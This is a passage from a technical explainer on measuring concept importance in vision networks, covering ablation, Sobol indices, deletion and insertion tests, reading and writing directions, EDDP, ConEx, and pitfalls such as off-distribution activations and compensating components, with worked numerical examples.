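In the three-channel example, object cells had the descriptor (3, 1, b) and background cells (1, 3, b), where the brightness b was 4 in one image and 0 in the other. Suppose that a classifier computes y = x₁ − x₂ in each cell and ignores brightness. One way to remove component j, called mean ablation, is to replace a descriptor's score p_j on it by the average score, which is zero:

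$$x'=x-p_j\,\xi_j$$

The first two channels average 1.5 and 2.5, because background cells outnumber object cells three to one. Removing the second component sets both channels to these averages in every cell, which makes y = 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. The outputs are the same in both images:

| Cell | y before | y without the first component | y without the second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 2 | 2 | −1 |
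| Background | −2 | −2 | −1 |

Removing the component with the greatest variance changes nothing, but removing the second component gives every cell the same output, so the classifier can no longer tell the object from the background.

### A slight push

ACE ranks its concepts by a score from Kim and colleagues that needs no ablation. Let a be the activations for an image, g the rest of the network up to the score for one class, and v the concept's direction. The directional derivative

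$$D_v(a)=\nabla g(a)\cdot v$$

is the rate at which the class score rises when one pushes the activations along v. The concept's importance is the percentage of the class's images in which this rate is positive.

In the three-channel example, D is correctly 0 for brightness and √2 for the second component. But counting signs ignores the size of the effect. If the classifier gave brightness a weight of 0.001, D would be positive everywhere and brightness would score 100%.

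A derivative also describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose the output is min(u, 1), where u is the amount of a concept. At u = 3 the derivative is zero, yet removing the concept lowers the output from 1 to 0. Fel and colleagues (2022) add that large networks have noisy gradients, and that the score gets noisier the farther the chosen layer is from the output.

### Masking concepts at random

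CRAFT therefore uses larger changes. It multiplies the coefficient of each concept by a random number M_i between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered coefficients, and records the output Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, a measure from the study of how uncertain inputs affect a calculation:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

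The numerator is the amount Y varies when only M_i changes and all the other masks M_∼i stay fixed, averaged over many settings of those other masks. It includes both the concept's own effect and its interactions with other concepts.

If each concept simply adds a contribution c_i to the output, the index reduces to c_i² divided by the sum of the squared contributions. Contributions of 3 and 1 give indices of 0.9 and 0.1, and so do contributions of −3 and 1, so the index is the same whether a concept is evidence for a class or against it.

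Such scores can help explain mistakes. When ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, the two most influential concepts were ones that Fel and colleagues named "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in pictures of people using shovels.

### Checking the importance scores

Importance scores need a test of their own. In Fel and colleagues (2023), C-Deletion sets the concepts' coefficients to zero one after another, starting with the most important, and plots the class score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. For example, three concepts that contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a score of 10 give:

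| Order of removal | Score at each step | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution first | 10, 4, 1, 0 | 10 |
| Smallest contribution first | 10, 9, 6, 0 | 20 |

C-Insertion starts with no concepts and adds the most important ones first, so a larger area under the output curve is better. C-μFidelity removes random sets of concepts and computes the correlation between the total importance of each set and the drop in the output.

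The 2022 study ran deletion and insertion tests on more than 100,000 images. Ranking concepts by Sobol index produced steeper curves than ranking them by directional derivative, whether the concepts came from NMF, PCA or either of two other factorizations. The 2023 study compared eight importance estimates on ten ImageNet classes, using NMF concepts from four depths of ResNet-50. In the published curves, the estimates generally became more faithful toward the end of the network.

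There is a mathematical reason to expect good results in the penultimate layer. The class score there is a weighted sum of the activations, so concept i, with coefficient u_i and direction v_i, contributes exactly u_i v_iᵀw. Fel and colleagues worked out what the common estimates return in this case:

| Estimate | How it works | Value in the penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score | v_iᵀw |
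| Gradient × input | Slope times the coefficient | u_i v_iᵀw |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes along a path from zero, times the coefficient | Proportional to u_i v_iᵀw |
| Occlusion | Drop in the score without the concept | u_i v_iᵀw |
| RISE | Average score under random masks that keep the concept | A constant plus half of u_i v_iᵀw |
| VarGrad | Variance of the slope under added noise | 0 |

Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank the concepts by their true contributions, so they get the best possible deletion and insertion scores and a C-μFidelity correlation of 1. The plain gradient ignores how much of the concept the image contains, and VarGrad gives every concept the same score. The Sobol index isn't guaranteed the best scores because it would rank a contribution of −3 above one of 1.

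The proof depends on the weighted sum, so it does not extend to earlier layers. It also concerns the output that the network computes from the rebuilt activations, which may differ from its original output. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, derive a limit on this difference:

$$\text{error in the output}\le L\times\text{error in the activations}$$

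L is the maximum rate at which the output can change as the activations change. If the later layers multiply some direction by 20, a reconstruction error of 0.1 along it shifts the output by 2. A dictionary can therefore explain nearly all the variance in the activations and still lose something the output depends on.

When the remaining calculation is not a weighted sum, the concepts' contributions need not add up to the output, which introduces an additional error. Kůr and colleagues show how to bound this error as well. But even a perfect result does not confirm that the concepts are meaningful. Rotating all the channels at random and then reversing the rotation rebuilds the activations exactly, even if none of the rotated channels has a meaning.

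A concept's importance for a class can also hide differences between images in that class. In the 2023 study, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the lemon pictures. In pictures where the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. The concept scores for individual images also suggested that the classifier had called an orange a lemon because the peel had a similar texture.

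### Writing and reading directions

The tests so far use the same direction to measure a concept and to change it. This works in the three-channel example because the components are uncorrelated and at right angles. In general, the direction in which a network writes a concept into its activations differs from the direction a detector or later layer should use to read it.

Suppose that a descriptor is

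$$x=\alpha s+\beta d$$

where α is the amount of the concept, s is its writing direction, and βd is unrelated variation, called a distractor. To recover α, one needs a reading direction w with wᵀs = 1 and wᵀd = 0. In the earlier example with true and false statements, s was (1, 0) and d was (1, 1), so w is (1, −1).

If one knows only the reading direction, one can estimate the writing direction from the values z = wᵀx:

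$$\hat{s}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,z)}{\mathrm{var}(z)}$$

This works because the distractor is uncorrelated with α and drops out of the covariance.

Subtracting (wᵀx)s removes the concept and leaves only βd. Removing the part of x along w instead turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0) into (−0.5, −0.5). A detector that reads along w now gives the same output for both, but a later unit that reads the first channel can still respond to them differently. The concept might then appear unimportant because the ablation left some of it behind.

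Testing along the wrong direction can also produce a false positive. Suppose a class score depends only on the second channel, so its weights are (0, 1). Pushing the activations along the concept's reading direction, w = (1, −1), changes the score, but pushing them along s = (1, 0) does not. The score therefore does not depend on the concept, even though the test along w suggests that it does.

### Learning both directions without labels

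*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) introduces EDDP, a label-free method that learns a reading direction and a writing direction for each concept. Its detectors sort patches into overlapping groups, and training favors putting each patch in few groups and avoiding groups that are nearly empty or too large.

EDDP estimates each writing direction with the covariance formula, using only patches in which the detector finds the concept. This avoids a bias that arises when concepts exclude each other. A patch that shows a car usually does not show a tree, so the amounts of the two are negatively correlated across all patches. An estimate for "car" based on all patches would therefore point partly away from "tree". An extra training term pushes each reading direction toward a right angle with the other concepts'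 writing directions.

The method also uses the network's own weights. It moves an image's descriptors to a point on every detector's decision boundary, where no detector indicates whether its concept is present. It then feeds them into the remaining layers and favors detectors that make the network's prediction as uncertain as possible. If the detectors have found what the network relies on, removing all their evidence should make its prediction uncertain. The EDDP-U variant moves the descriptors to the nearest such point, while EDDP-C moves them only along the writing directions.

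Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested EDDP on artificial data in which the concepts were known. They gave three concepts and two distractors random directions in an eight-dimensional space, generally not at right angles to each other. Each image had two patches, each containing a different concept, and the pair of concepts determined the image's class. A small network learned to recognize the classes with 96.3% accuracy.

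EDDP found all three concepts without labels. Each detector marked exactly the right patches, and the learned writing directions matched the true ones. The typical error in the amount of a concept was 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 5. Without the right-angle term, the detectors still marked the right patches, but the error rose to 0.31 and the writing directions were less accurate. A method that detects a concept correctly may therefore still fail to change it correctly.

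Real networks have no known directions to compare with, so the researchers took images containing a concept, gradually altered the pixels to increase the detector's response, and tracked how the descriptors moved. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to this movement. This is encouraging, but a similarity of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and the altered images may produce activations that ordinary photographs do not.

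They also compared how well the directions matched annotated concepts with how strongly they affected the output. Precision is the share of the patches a detector marks that contain its concept, which Doumanoglou and colleagues named afterward using annotated images. Influence is the average size of the network's response, over all classes, to pushes along a direction. With 448 directions, the results for two networks were:

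| Method | ResNet-18, precision | ResNet-18, influence | VGG-16, precision | VGG-16, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| NMF | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| EDDP-U | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| EDDP-C | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

In ResNet-18, the directions that were easiest to interpret had the least influence. Three other networks showed the same tendency, mostly with much smaller differences, but VGG-16 did not. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest this is because a direction that mixes several concepts affects many classes, while a direction for a single concept affects only a few. A direction for "bed" should matter for bedrooms but not for beaches, so averaging over all classes lowers its score. High average influence is therefore not a sign that a method has found the right concepts.

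### Concept-based attribution in 2026

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine a concept's location in the image with its effect on the prediction. ConEx is not label-free in the sense used here. A language model proposes attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model finds them in the images. To measure a concept's effect, ConEx blanks out the regions where it is active and calculates the relative drop in the probability p of the class:

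$$\text{effect}=\frac{p_{\text{before}}-p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

On ResNet-50, ConEx scored better than three label-free methods in tests that gradually revealed or masked concepts. MCD, the best of the three, represents each concept as a group of directions instead of a single one:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 43.7 | 11.3 |
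| ACE | 44.9 | 10.8 |
| MCD | 48.2 | 9.6 |
| ConEx | 51.2 | 8.7 |

Elisha and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds built from a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Removing one part at a time shows how much the classifier depends on each part. ConEx scored 0.64 on a measure of whether explanations highlight only the important parts, and the best of five heat-map methods scored 0.61. But ConEx received the list of parts in advance, so this experiment tests its importance scores, not how well it discovers concepts.

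Some methods need no access to the activations. For example, *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests whether smiling affects a model's judgment that a face is male. It uses a vision-language model to retrieve pictures of smiling faces, then locates and hides the mouth in each. A change in the output would show that the model depends on the mouth region, but not which direction in the activations carries the information. The method therefore complements a test of a direction found by PCA or NMF but cannot replace it.

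### Activations the network has never produced

An ablation can create activations that no real input would. In the three-channel example, the first two channels of every cell add up to 4. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, 2 − x₁ − x₂). It outputs 0 in every real cell, but setting both channels to zero raises its output to 2. The classifier's answer may then change because of a unit that is normally inactive. Mean ablation avoids this problem here because it keeps the sum at 4, but removing the second component still turns every cell into a blend of one quarter object and three quarters background, which never occurs in the images.

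Rebuilding activations from a dictionary can have a similar effect. PCA can return negative numbers where the network only outputs positive ones. In the 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues, PCA's reconstructions for ResNet-50 scored 0.36 on a measure of distance from real activations, compared with 0.29 for NMF and k-means.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways that make a false explanation appear correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews several remedies, including replacing a component's value with its value from another real input and choosing the replacement that distorts the output least. Neither guarantees a natural combination of values, because a value that is normal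 by itself may never occur together with the other components' values.

A successful intervention does not prove that the network uses that exact direction. Pushing activations far enough along almost any direction will change the output, so Doumanoglou and colleagues compare each concept with random directions. Korznikov and colleagues also found that partly random autoencoders worked about as well as fully trained ones for editing facts.

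### Backups and counterweights

A concept can also seem unimportant because another concept produces the same output. Suppose that the output is max(u₁, u₂) and both concepts are present with a strength of 1. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so testing them separately suggests that neither matters. Removing both lowers the output to 0. Random masking can reveal this because it varies both concepts at once. With CRAFT's masks, each concept in this example has a Sobol index of 0.6.

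*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) searches for whole sets of concepts that explain a prediction. The first kind is a smallest set that preserves the prediction when everything else is erased. The second kind is a smallest set whose removal changes the prediction. In the example above, each concept alone is a set of the first kind, and only the pair is a set of the second kind.

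Checking combinations of concepts is difficult because just 25 concepts form more than 33 million sets. Canizales and colleagues make each check much faster by assuming that restoring a concept never moves the network away from its original prediction. A concept that lowers the score for the predicted class can violate this assumption. In practice, erasing one concept may also change the strength of others.

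Some backups appear only after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes attention heads in language models that become more important when researchers remove others. The damage from removing a component can therefore differ considerably from the component's direct contribution to the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across ordinary text, but it was imperfect and noisy.

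A component can also matter mainly because it cancels another. Suppose an early component adds 5 to a score and a later one subtracts 60% of that amount, so the score is 5 − 3 = 2. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2, to 0. Removing the later one raises the score by 3. The size of these changes makes the component that counteracts the evidence seem more important than the one that supplies it. The paired autoencoder features that Delisle and Tan studied are an extreme case, because the two cancel each other and removing one exposes the other's signal.

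*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that removing a component completely tests only one strength, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from a counterweight that responds in proportion. Reducing the component in steps can help tell the two apart. In the example, halving the early component lowers the score to 1, halfway between the original score and zero. A backup that switches on at a threshold would instead produce a sudden jump.

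### What planted concepts can settle

With natural networks, it is hard to know whether a surprising result comes from the network or the test. Researchers can avoid this by planting concepts whose directions or effects they know. They can then count how many of those directions a method recovers and how many false ones it reports, and check whether its importance scores match the true effects. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* applies this idea to interventions. It scores methods for detecting misleading interventions on cases where it is known whether the intervention misleads.

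Failure on planted concepts is often more informative than success. If a method misses directions that fit its own assumptions, we have little reason to trust it where those assumptions may not hold. Success may only show that the researchers built the data to suit the method. In the test of EDDP, every descriptor was a sum of straight directions, as EDDP assumes. The amount of a concept was at most 2.25 where it was absent and at least 2.75 where it was present, which left a clear gap. The data also had fewer concepts than dimensions, unlike the harder planted test that Korznikov and colleagues used on sparse autoencoders.

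Natural concepts may lie along curves in activation space, differ greatly in frequency, or occur together so often that researchers cannot vary them separately. Training can also produce components that take over when another is removed, or that counteract another's effect, and a simple artificial network lacks these. Results from tests with planted concepts would apply better to real networks if researchers varied these properties one at a time and measured when each method begins to fail.

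Researchers can also plant a concept in the task instead of the activations. For example, they could train a network on photographs in which a small symbol determines the correct answer, then compare the effect of erasing the symbol from the picture with the effect of removing the concept a method has found. If the network answers correctly whatever else the picture shows, it must use the symbol, but it can represent the symbol in different ways. Similarly, the networks of Lampinen and colleagues could not have solved their task without the hard feature. However, as the "exclusive or" example illustrates, a network can compute the same feature from different internal units, so knowing that it must use a concept does not reveal which direction is correct.
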